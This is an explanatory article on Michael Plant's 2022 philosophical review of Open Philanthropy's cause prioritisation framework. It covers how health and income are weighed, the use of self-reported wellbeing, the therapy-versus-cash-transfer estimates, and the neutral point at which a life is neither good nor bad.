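# Michael Plant's philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's cause prioritisation framework

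## The review and the framework it examines

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff try to choose causes by how much good a dollar does, so they need a way to compare unlike results, such as a child surviving malaria and a family having a higher income. In November 2021 they published their method, the Global Health and Wellbeing framework. Michael Plant's *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, dated 15 July 2022, is a critique of that method.

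Plant is a philosopher who directs the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that ranks charities by their effect on how happy or satisfied people report being. He wrote the review as a "red-team" exercise, a deliberate search for weaknesses in something he thought was already good. Contests on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, partly prompted it. Plant told Open Philanthropy about the piece before it came out. He wrote it for the funder and for anyone considering using the same method, and he thought much of it also applied to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. He was not a neutral reader, because he had already argued elsewhere for judging charities by people's self-reports, and the review recommends that Open Philanthropy do some of this.

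The review concerns only one part of the funder's giving. Open Philanthropy uses the framework to value near-term health and income gains for humans. The framework does not cover farm animals or longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the moral priority. Longtermism underlies much of the case for grants on pandemics and advanced AI. Plant sets it aside in his first footnote, and in a later one he limits the discussion to how good outcomes are, leaving out what anyone is obliged to do about them.

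### How the framework scores a grant

The framework measures good against the value of one extra dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year, which was roughly US GDP per head when Open Philanthropy chose that figure. A grant that does this much good for each dollar spent scores 1x. Alexander Berger and Peter Favaloro, who wrote the framework, assume that wellbeing rises with the natural logarithm of income, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. A dollar is therefore worth a hundred times as much to someone on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000, and a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody.

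Raising one person's income by a fraction x for a year is then worth $50,000 × ln(1 + x). The factor of $50,000 is set so that the first extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 is worth one dollar, and it adds no further moral judgement. A rise of one in the natural logarithm of income, called one log unit, is worth $50,000. That is one person earning about 2.7 times as much for a year, or roughly a hundred people each earning 1% more. Doubling one person's income for a year is worth about $35,000, whatever their starting income.

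The framework measures health using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), roughly one year of healthy life lost. Losing ten years to an early death counts as ten DALYs, while living ten years with an illness 20% as bad as death counts as two. In practice, early death accounts for most of the total, including about 94% of the malaria DALYs in sub-Saharan Africa, so weighing health against income is largely a matter of weighing longer lives against higher incomes.

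Before 2021 the funder valued averting a DALY at $50,000, the same as one log unit of income. Berger recalls that it chose this number because similar figures appeared in the older health economics literature, it was close to the British government's threshold for health spending, and it was consistent with GiveWell's rankings. He had also thought that a year of life could not sensibly be worth much more than GDP per head, which he later decided was a mistake. The 2021 framework doubled the value to $100,000, or two log units, so averting one DALY now counts as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%.

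A grant's score is its value divided by its cost. A charity that averts a DALY for $100 scores $100,000 / $100 = 1,000x, which meets the bar of "roughly 1,000x" that Open Philanthropy set for new grants. At the old weight, the same charity would have scored 500x. Cash transfers to very poor households score around 100x, because the recipients are about a hundred times poorer than the benchmark earner. To reach 1,000x, an income programme has to give two people 1% more income for a year for each dollar spent.

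The doubling did not raise every score equally. A charity that only raises incomes kept its old score. The score of one that only prevents child deaths rose by only about half, because in the same update the funder adopted GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages, which count fewer DALYs for a child's death than its earlier method did. A vitamin A programme in Kenya, which has both kinds of benefit, went from 747x to 977x. Berger and Favaloro wanted a single bar so that money could move from programmes with lower marginal returns to those with higher ones. But they were not very confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were right even to within a factor of two.

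### The evidence for the new weight

Open Philanthropy concluded that its old weight on health was too low, based on studies of people's preferences, data on life satisfaction, and the values used by organisations such as GiveWell, the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health and the World Health Organization.

The preference studies measure how people trade money against the risk of death, in surveys or in choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Someone who would give up 3% of a year's income for an extra hundredth of a year of life values a year at three times annual income. For small trades, that is the same as three log units, so the funder can put all the evidence on one scale.

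| Evidence | Value of a year of life, in log units of income |
|---|---|
| Preference studies in rich countries | 2.5 to 4 |
| Rich-country results extrapolated to the global poverty line | 0.5 to 4 |
| Survey for GiveWell in rural Kenya and Ghana | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | about 4 |
| GiveWell's own weights | 1.6 |
| Lancet Commission | 2.3 |
| World Health Organization's former threshold | up to 3 |
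| **Open Philanthropy's choice in 2021** | **2** |

Individual estimates vary a good deal more than the ranges suggest. One study in rural Bangladesh implied that people valued a year of life at about 62% of a year's income, while one in China implied about seven times that income. The life-satisfaction figure comes from a chart by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers. It implies that the income of someone near the global poverty line would have to rise about 64-fold for their reported satisfaction to double. If doubling a person's satisfaction for a year is worth as much as giving them another year at the original level, a year of life is worth ln 64, or about 4 log units. The inference holds only if zero on the survey scale means zero wellbeing, which Plant disputes.

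Two is a low value given this table. Berger and Favaloro gave four reasons for not going higher. First, they did not want to stray far from GiveWell, partly out of respect for its deliberations and partly because most of their lifesaving money went through it. Second, high values in poor countries would have been hard to reconcile with the evidence from rich ones, where people seem to pay proportionally more for safety. Third, they wanted to avoid a large change that they might have to reverse. Fourth, they already favoured health more than other philanthropists did. They conceded that any particular choice "seems fairly arbitrary" and preferred a round number because it made the arbitrariness visible. Presenting the number this way was honest, but it left open what quantity they were guessing, and Plant's criticism starts there.

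### The weights since 2021

The funder has kept both weights. It still valued a DALY at $100,000 in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives that figure and the same formula for income. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) reports that Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving presented the $100,000 value as current at a workshop in March 2026, and said the organisation had no standard value for a unit of self-reported wellbeing.

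The next month, Coefficient Giving released *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a calculator for estimating the value of faster economic growth. It does not revise the framework's weights for health or income. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy, who built the calculator, values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of the US health department's range. That figure is for Americans and in ordinary dollars. Dividing it by US GDP per head of about $90,000 gives roughly three log units, which is within the range of two to six that the 2021 framework had left open for rich countries.

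The bar has changed much more. It was about 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022, the month of Plant's review. In 2023 Open Philanthropy raised it to slightly over 2,000x, which meant averting a DALY for about $50. Its assets had fallen by around a third since the end of 2021, it saw more opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks, and it was finding better grants through its newer health programmes. The bar was still 2,000x in March 2026 but fell to 1,000x later that year. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase from an earlier commitment of $175 million.

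These swings in the bar do not change the weights that Plant criticises. The bar depends on how much money is available and how many good grants compete for it, whereas the weights reflect a view about what is worth having.

### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy does not try to measure all its grants on the framework's scale, for reasons that go back to *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and later chief executive of the organisation. Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. Such a set mixes beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, instead of putting everything behind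 its best guess.

His clearest example was chickens. Karnofsky estimated that a leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against battery cages could achieve the equivalent of a year of hen life for a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens do not matter. Averaging over these possibilities would rely on very poorly grounded inputs and would probably direct nearly all the money to one of the two causes.

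One of Karnofsky's arguments for spreading money across worldviews relies on diminishing returns. Suppose ten times the money in a cause does only twice the good, and one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others. Putting everything behind the favourite then yields 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while an even spread yields 5 + 9 = 14. The argument fails if the favourite looks better by orders of magnitude, as Karnofsky acknowledged, and some people think focusing on the far future is that much better.

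By 2018 Open Philanthropy was planning to divide its capital into buckets, each a share of the money to be spent by the standards of one worldview. Three worldviews stood out:

- The long-termist worldview judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview judges them by how much they improve human lives over a shorter horizon, and leaves animals out.
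- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview keeps the shorter horizon but gives animals significant moral weight.

The 2021 framework belongs to the human-centric near-termist part of this scheme. It puts everything in that part on one scale, although Open Philanthropy called it an open question whether Global Health and Wellbeing should contain further worldviews.

Such a division could, for example, separate views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, so adding happy people is good. On a person-affecting view, adding happy people doesn't matter, though making people happier does.

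Plant argues that nobody can trade health against income without taking a position on what wellbeing is, how bad death is and how to count future people, and that Open Philanthropy had taken such positions without stating or defending them. He recommends that it spell out its philosophical assumptions and adopt more worldviews within Global Health and Wellbeing, as he thinks its own policy of diversification requires. He also recommends a modest list of additions, including a worldview based on self-reported happiness and life satisfaction. He accepts worldview diversification and argues from it, but he takes a worldview to be a set of philosophical assumptions, which is narrower than Karnofsky's definition. The case for more buckets depends partly on which definition one uses.

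## Measuring wellbeing by choices or by self-reports

Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of wellbeing, or what is ultimately good for a person. According to hedonism, wellbeing is happiness, meaning a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. According to desire theories, it is getting what one wants. According to objective-list theories, it is having certain goods, such as knowledge, love and achievement, which may also include happiness or satisfied desires.

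Plant thinks survey questions about how people feel in the moment suit hedonism, while questions about how satisfied they are with their lives suit desire theories, because people answer them by comparing the life they have with the life they want. He has no obvious measure for objective list theories, but he would be surprised if any such list excluded happiness and satisfaction. He therefore thinks self-reports capture at least part of wellbeing whichever theory is right.

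Life satisfaction matches desire theories less closely than Plant suggests. A commenter on the forum pointed out that it reflects desires about one's life as a whole and misses more specific ones, and that people can only judge what they know about. Someone whose business partner is secretly robbing them may report being very satisfied while one of their strongest desires goes unmet. Berger also denied, in his written reply to the review, that the two kinds of question neatly track different theories. Plant objected that Berger gave no argument for this, but the commenter's point provides one.

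### The charge of inconsistency

Plant starts from the idea that income and health are good for people only as means to something else. If that is right, the exchange rate between them has to depend on how much each contributes to that further good, and a funder that sets such a rate should say what the good is. Someone who holds an objective-list theory of wellbeing could reply that health is good in itself, but could hardly say the same of income.

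The framework does rely on self-reports in places. At a seminar in January 2022, Favaloro defended the logarithmic curve with survey data in which a 10% rise in income has the same effect on reported wellbeing at every income level. One of the estimates for the value of a year of life was also based on life satisfaction.

But at the same seminar, Berger was doubtful about using self-reported wellbeing as the common unit. He saw the appeal of a single scale for every outcome, but said that different questions lead to totally different answers about what is valuable, and that life satisfaction is "sort of a random subjective question" without "a deeply privileged normative status". He added that a hedonistic utilitarian would care more about momentary happiness, and that most of Open Philanthropy's staff weren't hedonistic utilitarians.

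Plant finds these positions hard to combine. If life satisfaction is the natural measure for a desire theory and still has no special status, Berger seems to reject desire theories as well as hedonism, which leaves only objective list theories. And if the surveys are good enough to determine the shape of the income curve, Plant sees no reason to limit them to that use, since they could also measure the harm of loneliness, unemployment, crime or war, which income and health capture only in part.

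The same commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy might trust life satisfaction as a correlate of what matters in ordinary programmes but still refuse to make it the target. The worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Coercion, direct manipulation of the brain, or a change in how people judge their lives could all raise their ratings. The commenter thought treating depression was probably just very good for the patient, but could see why a funder might suspect that it partly changes how patients judge their lives. Berger similarly thought that noisy measures are informative when they agree, but that no single survey question should become the ultimate goal.

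This answers the charge of contradiction but does not meet Plant's underlying request, because Berger and Favaloro never said what the correlate is supposed to correlate with. Goodhart's law is also no special reason to prefer income and DALYs, since they are proxies too.

### Choices between money and risk

Much of the framework's evidence on the value of a year of life comes from people's choices, which economists summarise as the value of a statistical life. Suppose people who earn $600 a year would each give up $6 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand of them would together pay $60,000 and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $60,000. If they have 40 years left on average, a year of life is worth $1,500, or 2.5 times their annual income. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*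 notes that this method values only reductions in the risk of death, while funders also have to weigh illness and poverty.

Plant argues that figures based on people's choices matter morally only on a desire theory of wellbeing, since they don't measure how people feel. Many desire theorists also exclude desires that rest on ignorance or faulty reasoning, and Plant thinks most of these choices rest on such desires, because people are bad at reasoning about small probabilities.

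Plant's main example is the 2019 survey in Kenya and Ghana that IDinsight, a research organisation, ran for GiveWell. The survey's estimate for the value of a year of life was 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Only about 34% of respondents could tell that a 1 in 100 risk of death is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk, although it is five times as large. In another part of the survey, 38% did not accept that the equivalent of $10 million in cash transfers would do more good than saving one life. Plant would give little or no weight to such answers, or at least to those of people who failed the comprehension tests.

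The 34% figure is a serious problem because the method depends on people understanding the risks they are trading. The 38% figure less clearly reflects a mistake, since some respondents may have understood the question and thought that no sum of money outweighs a life. Plant also asked what made the American studies that Berger and Favaloro relied on "the best", given that the same doubts apply to them.

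Dropping the preference studies would not obviously help the causes Plant favours, though. Without them, the funder would be left with the life-satisfaction estimate of about 4 log units, which is at the top of the range the preference studies support. It would then face pressure to give health more weight, unless it also interpreted the satisfaction scale differently, as Plant thinks it should.

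Plant also uses mistaken predictions to explain why self-reports should reveal new priorities. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in 2007 that people forecast their feelings badly because they focus on whatever is easy to picture and forget that they will adapt to some conditions but not others. Plant expects such errors to make donors overrate visible problems such as poverty and underrate depression and chronic pain.

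The DALY's disability weights have a similar weakness, because they come from members of the public comparing pairs of conditions they may never have had. At The Unjournal's workshop in March 2026, Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute compared the weights for 16 conditions with the life satisfaction of people living with them. Depression was associated with the largest loss, more than one point out of ten, and mental health conditions ranked much higher than their disability weights would suggest. The data were correlational and covered Europeans aged 45 and over, so they show that the two methods disagree, but not how much treatment would help people in Africa, which a funder choosing between programmes there needs to know.

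### Therapy against cash transfers

Plant's evidence on treatment is his own institute's comparison of two charities, StrongMinds and GiveDirectly. StrongMinds, which works mainly in Uganda and Zambia, offers group therapy for depression led by people without clinical training. Groups of five to ten meet for 90 minutes once or twice a week, for four to eight weeks. GiveDirectly gives about $1,000 to very poor people.

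The institute's researchers pooled the results of existing studies in two meta-analyses, one on therapy and one on cash. Because the studies used different questionnaires, the researchers converted the effects to standard deviations. They then estimated how long the benefits lasted, added them up over time and divided by cost. They now report results in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one year.

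The two interventions being compared help different groups of people. As the Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* explains, therapy goes to poor people with depression, while cash goes to poor people in general, most of whom have no particular need for therapy.

Happier Lives Institute (2021) first estimated that therapy was 12 times as cost-effective as cash, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 24. In April 2022 the researchers included benefits to other household members, which lowered the estimate to the 9 times cited in Plant's review, based on about 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 for therapy and 8 for cash. Plant noted that this exceeded GiveWell's threshold at the time of seven to eight times cash.

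In March 2023 GiveWell published its own assessment, which cut the estimate for therapy to 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 2.3 times cash.

| Step in the estimate | Institute, 2022 | GiveWell, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect on the recipient, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adjustment for recipients saying what researchers want to hear | none | × 0.8 |
| Further adjustment for unpublished weak results | none | × 0.85 |
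| Adjustment for weaker effects outside trials | none | × 0.75 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Benefit to each other household member, as a share of the recipient's | 53% | 15% |
| Household size | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| Cost per recipient | $170 | $105 |
| **WELLBYs per $1,000** | **77** | **17** |

The household benefits made the most difference. The institute had estimated them from three studies of families in unusual situations: children traumatised by road accidents, children with a severe neurological illness, and children with psychiatric illness. In two of these studies, the therapy was for the caregiver and aimed partly at the relationship with the sick child, so GiveWell doubted that the results would apply to ordinary households. In the third, the parents' depression scores had worsened, but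 the institute had counted this as an improvement. Correcting that error alone lowered the share from 53% to 38%.

GiveWell acknowledged that most of the other cuts were guesses, and its range ran from 0.4 to 7.5 times cash. Together, the table's three adjustments for bias and scale halve the effect. GiveWell's confidence in the institute's figures was further lowered by implications it found unintuitive, such as that treating about 20 people for depression did more good than preventing a child's death. Plant would say this relies on the kind of intuition that self-reports are supposed to correct.

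In its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the institute said the evidence clearly supported only about 5% of the reduction. It found another 45% plausible but of uncertain size, was unsympathetic to the 35% that came from household benefits, and rejected the 15% that came from shorter-lasting effects. In a comment on *Two big picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*, it added that such discounts can accumulate until the result depends more on the researcher's interpretation than on the evidence. That worry is fair, but leaving out a discount is also a judgement, because it assumes there is no bias.

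Later evidence mostly supported GiveWell's view of household effects. In November 2023 the institute's revised analysis, *Talking through depression*, used five trials instead of two and put the household share at 16%, very close to GiveWell's guess of 15%. The estimate for therapy fell from 62 to 30 WELLBYs per $1,000. The Happier Lives Institute's *Changelog* (2024) reports that it then rose to 47 in August 2024 and fell to 40 that November, while the figure for cash fell to 7.55. Therapy is now estimated to be 5.3 times as cost-effective as cash. The Happier Lives Institute's *Happier Lives Fund* (2026) still used the November 2024 estimate for therapy in July 2026, when it calculated that $7,818 given to StrongMinds produced 316 WELLBYs.

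The two sides are closer than their estimates of 17 and 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 suggest. The institute now estimates that treating one person yields 1.8 WELLBYs, the same as GiveWell's 2023 estimate. Their estimates differ because the institute currently puts the cost at about $45 per person, while GiveWell used $105. The agreement on benefit may be partly a coincidence, because the charity has changed how it delivers therapy, and applying GiveWell's discounts to today's programme could give a lower figure.

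StrongMinds' costs have continued to fall. Happier Lives Institute (2025) reported that the charity spent $23 per person in 2024, and that reaching $20 would raise its score to 90 WELLBYs per $1,000. This projection assumes the cheaper version works as well. The institute rates the quality of the evidence on StrongMinds as low to moderate and calls the lack of a relevant randomised trial a core uncertainty. The charity is raising money for such a trial.

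### What the lower number leaves

At 5.3 times as good as cash, therapy no longer meets the threshold that Plant cited. But his argument requires only that self-reports rank causes differently from the framework, and by the institute's estimates, self-reports still rank therapy well above cash. Even GiveWell's best guess was that therapy is about twice as good as cash.

The case that self-reports favour mental health in particular has weakened more. The institute now ranks three other kinds of programme above therapy: a campaign in Ghana against lead in cosmetics (about 105 WELLBYs per $1,000), treatment for malnourished children in Nigeria (about 66) and parenting programmes (about 50). Its researchers have studied the lead and malnutrition programmes less closely than therapy and expect those figures to fall with more scrutiny. But both programmes improve physical health, which conventional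 evaluators also look for, and GiveWell funds the Nigerian one.

Malaria nets might do well on this measure too. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), by the donor advisory group Giving What We Can, applied the institute's assumptions about malnutrition to the institute's older analysis of nets. When only improvements to people's lives were counted, nets came out about as cost-effective as the institute's top charities, though the estimate was highly uncertain. For this and other reasons, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet, and called the decision unusually difficult. The institute accepted that its assumptions were inconsistent, but replied that there is little direct evidence on how malaria affects reported wellbeing, whereas there is a lot for therapy.

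Self-reports therefore change the order of causes, but perhaps by less than Plant's example implied. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge, which also advises donors, said at The Unjournal's workshop that his team's estimates differed from the institute's by a factor of two to five at most. He thought this difference was important for dividing up a budget but small on the scale of all philanthropy.

### Hedonism and farm animals

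Berger thought that taking feelings more seriously would lead to farm animal welfare rather than human mental health, because most plausible arguments for hedonism end up as arguments for making farm animal welfare the dominant cause. Karnofsky's hen example suggests why. If chickens' feelings count, campaigns against cages can do far more good per dollar than malaria nets. Farm animal welfare was already the largest area of giving in Global Health and Wellbeing after GiveWell's recommendations, and Berger said that giving more weight to hedonism should make it larger still.

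Plant answered that he was not arguing from hedonism. He wanted Open Philanthropy to use people's reports of how their lives go, and he didn't see what this had to do with animals. He is right about life satisfaction, which animals can't report. But he had also argued that Open Philanthropy should allocate some money on hedonist grounds because many people take hedonism seriously, and Berger's reply applies to that argument.

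How much this matters depends on what the money is for. The framework compares benefits to humans, and Open Philanthropy has a separate worldview that includes animals. A hedonist spending a budget reserved for humans still has to choose between therapy, cash and malaria nets, and considering the suffering of chickens does not help with that choice.

### The funder's position since 2022

In August 2022, staff at the Happier Lives Institute entered an Open Philanthropy essay competition with a proposal to adopt the WELLBY for benefits that measures of health and income miss. By 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had not adopted it but sounded more open to the idea. Peter Hickman told The Unjournal's workshop that the lack of a standard value for wellbeing might be a "blind spot", and that the funder did not want to rule out valuing greater happiness for its own sake. He said the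 question would become pressing when a grant that raised wellbeing without raising income or health looked likely to meet the funder's threshold.

His main worry was that people might report feeling better to please the researchers, a bias for which GiveWell had taken off 20%. Therapy could also change how people use the scale. Someone who answers 5 before treatment and 6 afterwards may feel better, or may now mean something different by a 6. The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues correct for differences in scale use by asking respondents to rate short descriptions of imaginary lives as well as their own. In their American data, this raised the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction by about 60%, from 3.65 to 5.93 points on a 100-point scale for each log unit. Caspar Kaiser, a wellbeing researcher who chairs the Happier Lives Institute's board, pointed out that nobody yet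 knows whether cash or therapy changes how people use the scale, and suggested adding questions like Benjamin's to trials. He also thought that DALYs and income have similar problems, which people worry about less because the measures are older.

In The Unjournal's *Post-Workshop Survey Results* (2026), Hickman wrote that weights based on wellbeing were "plausibly better" than disability weights, and that four to seven WELLBYs per DALY was a better starting point than the ten he had assumed before. At $100,000 per DALY, this makes a WELLBY worth about $14,000 to $25,000. StrongMinds would then score roughly 570x to 1,000x at the institute's current estimate, and 1,100x to 2,000x if its therapy is as effective at $23 per person. Cash transfers would score about 110x to 190x, not far from the funder's usual 100x, so the conversion is at least not wildly wrong.

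On these numbers, therapy would mostly have missed the 2,000x bar at the time of the workshop, but it could plausibly meet the 1,000x bar that Coefficient Giving adopted later in 2026. But the conversion is one employee's tentative view, and Hickman also wrote that he did not think the subject was a priority for the organisation now. At the end of the workshop, he said that the key question in choosing between wellbeing and life-saving programmes was probably how bad it is to die, which the participants had not discussed.

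## The value of saving a life

How bad it is to die depends partly on how good the lost years would have been. To measure that on a wellbeing scale, a funder needs a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* explains that comparing therapy with cash requires only two assumptions: that one person's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's, and that a step from 4 to 5 is as big as a step from 8 to 9. Comparing therapy with malaria nets also requires a neutral point, because nets save lives.

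### The neutral point

In *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) gave one estimate of the value of a year of life as ln 64, or about 4 log units. They took it from a chart on which a 64-fold rise in income doubles life satisfaction. Plant described the doubling as a move from 4 to 8 out of 10, and pointed out that 8 is twice as good as 4 only if the neutral point is 0. If the neutral point is 5, the same move takes a person from a bad life, one point below neutral, to a good one, three points above it.

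If the scale is linear, one log unit of income adds 4 / ln 64 ≈ 0.96 points of satisfaction. A year lived at 4/10 is therefore worth (4 − N) / 0.96 log units, where N is the neutral point. A year at 2.3/10, which Plant gave as the average life satisfaction of the Kenyans in IDinsight's survey, is worth (2.3 − N) / 0.96.

| Neutral point | Value of a year at 4/10, in log units | Value of a year at 2.3/10, in log units |
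|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −2.8 |

With a neutral point of 5, extending either life does harm. Even with a neutral point of 2, a year of life at the Kenyan average is worth about a sixth of the two log units that Open Philanthropy assigns to it.

Favaloro and Berger considered a neutral point of 2 in a footnote and thought it would lower their estimate only slightly. They read the chart as a rise from 3.25 to 6.5, and with those numbers, a neutral point of 2 lowers the estimate from about 4.2 log units to 1.6. That is still more than the old weight of 1, as they said, but less than the 2 they adopted.

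Plant did not say where the neutral point should be. If it is 0, no life can be bad, because nobody can give a lower answer. If it is 5, extending the life of anyone who scores below 5 would be bad. He called anything in between "dangerously ad hoc". He also thought the idea that saving some very poor people could be bad for them was less absurd than it first sounds. If extreme poverty involves real suffering, as donors usually assume, it would be odd if hardly any extremely poor people had bad lives. Their lives may improve later, or they may be dissatisfied but happy, in which case the funder should be measuring happiness. Otherwise, he suggested, it might be better to improve those lives than to lengthen them.

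Berger replied that a neutral point of 5/10 was "somewhere between unreasonable and unconscionable", and that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the implication that saving human lives is almost always good. He added that with a low neutral point, Plant's other arguments would favour spending even more on saving lives. In another comment, John Halstead objected that Plant had never claimed the neutral point was 5. Plant's point was that the choice of neutral point matters and that Open Philanthropy had not publicly defended one. Halstead noted that even a neutral point of 2.5 would make much of the spending on malaria nets harmful.

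Berger's claim about spending also depends on how low the neutral point is. If it is 0, the satisfaction data support a weight of about 4, which would favour more lifesaving. If it is 2, they support roughly the weight the funder already uses.

Open Philanthropy avoids negative values by treating a year of life as equally good no matter how satisfied the person is. Favaloro and Berger worried that otherwise a year would be worth more in rich countries than in poor ones. If its value rose with the logarithm of income, a year for someone 100 times richer would be worth about 4.6 log units (ln 100) more. They found this deeply concerning, but noted that saving lives costs so much less in poor countries that the difference would rarely change where the money goes.

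Plant answered that the funder normally ignores fairness and tries to do the most good. He also thought it inconsistent to count the extra years a young person gains from being saved but not the extra wellbeing a happier person gains. One commenter accepted the implication that saving a happier person does more good, and would rather live a year as a wealthy American than as a poor Kenyan. Another replied that a bigger benefit to a person need not be a bigger moral gain, because benefits to the badly off may count for more. That view also favours saving a 20-year-old over a 70-year-old, who has already had more life. It would give the funder a coherent defence of its rule, but anyone who holds this view should also give extra weight to raising the incomes of the worst off.

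### Where people put the neutral point

Researchers have since asked people directly. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight results, most of them unpublished.

| Question or method | Respondents | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| Where on the ladder life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
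| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| At what level they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
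| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, but no survey found a value between 2.54 and 5.30. The six lower results average about 1.9, and the other two are above 5. Dupret and Plant attribute much of the spread to differences between the questions, since people give higher answers when asked about neutral wellbeing than when asked about death or a life worth living. An average of answers to such different questions is hard to interpret.

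For life satisfaction, most of these results support Berger's view that the neutral point is low. They are much weaker evidence about the people whose lives the funder saves, because only 70 respondents were from Africa. Those respondents' answer of 0.56 would make a year at 2.3/10 worth about 1.8 log units, close to the framework's weight. The British Treasury's guidance cites a neutral point of 2, from the unpublished study of 75 people, which would make the same year worth 0.3. Lowering the neutral point from 5 to 2 multiplies the value of a year at 7/10 by 2.5, but it changes the value of a year at 2.3/10 from negative to positive.

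Dupret and Plant think the right answer may depend on what wellbeing is. A hedonist has a reason to choose 5 on a happiness scale if people at 5 are neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, individuals may be the ones to decide when life is worth continuing, in which case survey answers should count for more. The two answers could be compatible, because people may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy when their life satisfaction is about 2.

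The assumption of a linear scale is also open to doubt. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK to choose between certain and risky life situations. Most chose as if a point near the bottom of the scale mattered more than one near the top. If wellbeing works this way, the positive values calculated above for a year of life are too low, and the negative ones should be even further below zero. But Plant distrusts choices under risk as a guide to wellbeing.

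*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers, allowing for mildly non-linear use of the scale. Effects rarely switched between positive and negative, but their relative sizes became unreliable. The value of a year of life in log units of income is also a relative size, so it would be imprecise even if the neutral point were correct.

### How bad death is at different ages

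Philosophers also disagree about how much a person loses by dying at a given age. According to deprivationism, how bad a death is depends on how much wellbeing the person would otherwise have had. On this view, a young child's death is usually worse than an adult's, because the child loses more years.

The time-relative interest account discounts the years lost to death when the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. An infant has few plans and no idea of the adult they would become. If a child loses 68 years but this connection is a fifth as strong as an adult's, the death counts as a loss of 68 × 0.2 ≈ 14 years, less than the 32 years an adult might lose. Plant noted that nobody has settled how to quantify this connection.

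Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, and that living longer therefore has no value for that person. Saving a life can still spare a family grief, and programmes such as malaria nets also raise children's later incomes. Favaloro and Berger roughly estimate that higher incomes account for about 30% of the measured benefit of GiveWell's child-survival charities. An Epicurean would discard most of the other 70%.

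Open Philanthropy was previously inconsistent about how many DALYs to count for the death of a child under five. The Global Burden of Disease project assumes a life expectancy of about 88 years for everyone, which gives more than 84 DALYs. Kenyan life tables give 68. An adult's death from malaria counts as 32 DALYs, and GiveWell gave a child's death 60% more weight, which implies 51. Open Philanthropy switched to that number in 2021.

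Plant inferred that the funder was rejecting deprivationism in favour of the time-relative account, but this doesn't follow from the number alone. Favaloro and Berger also suspected that the children a programme saves are poorer and less healthy than average and will not live as long as the life tables predict. A deprivationist could count fewer than 68 years for that reason.

GiveWell (2020) based its weights 60% on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% on the 2018 weights of one staff member, James Snowden, and 30% on years of life lost. Snowden's weights stood in for the staff's views, and years of life lost stood in for IDinsight's survey, whose results were too erratic to use age by age.

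GiveWell relied most on the donors' answers because it found them the most plausible, in particular because the other two sources did not distinguish deaths soon after birth from deaths at age one. It also found it implausible that, when deaths are measured by years of life lost, a stillbirth late in pregnancy counts for nothing while a death soon after birth counts for almost a whole lifetime. The donors' weights rise gradually from fetal development through early childhood, which resembles the time-relative account. But the donors also gave extra weight to ages 10 to 60, which GiveWell found sensible because people of those ages are most likely to have dependents. That reason concerns how an adult's death affects other people, rather than how bad it is for the person who dies.

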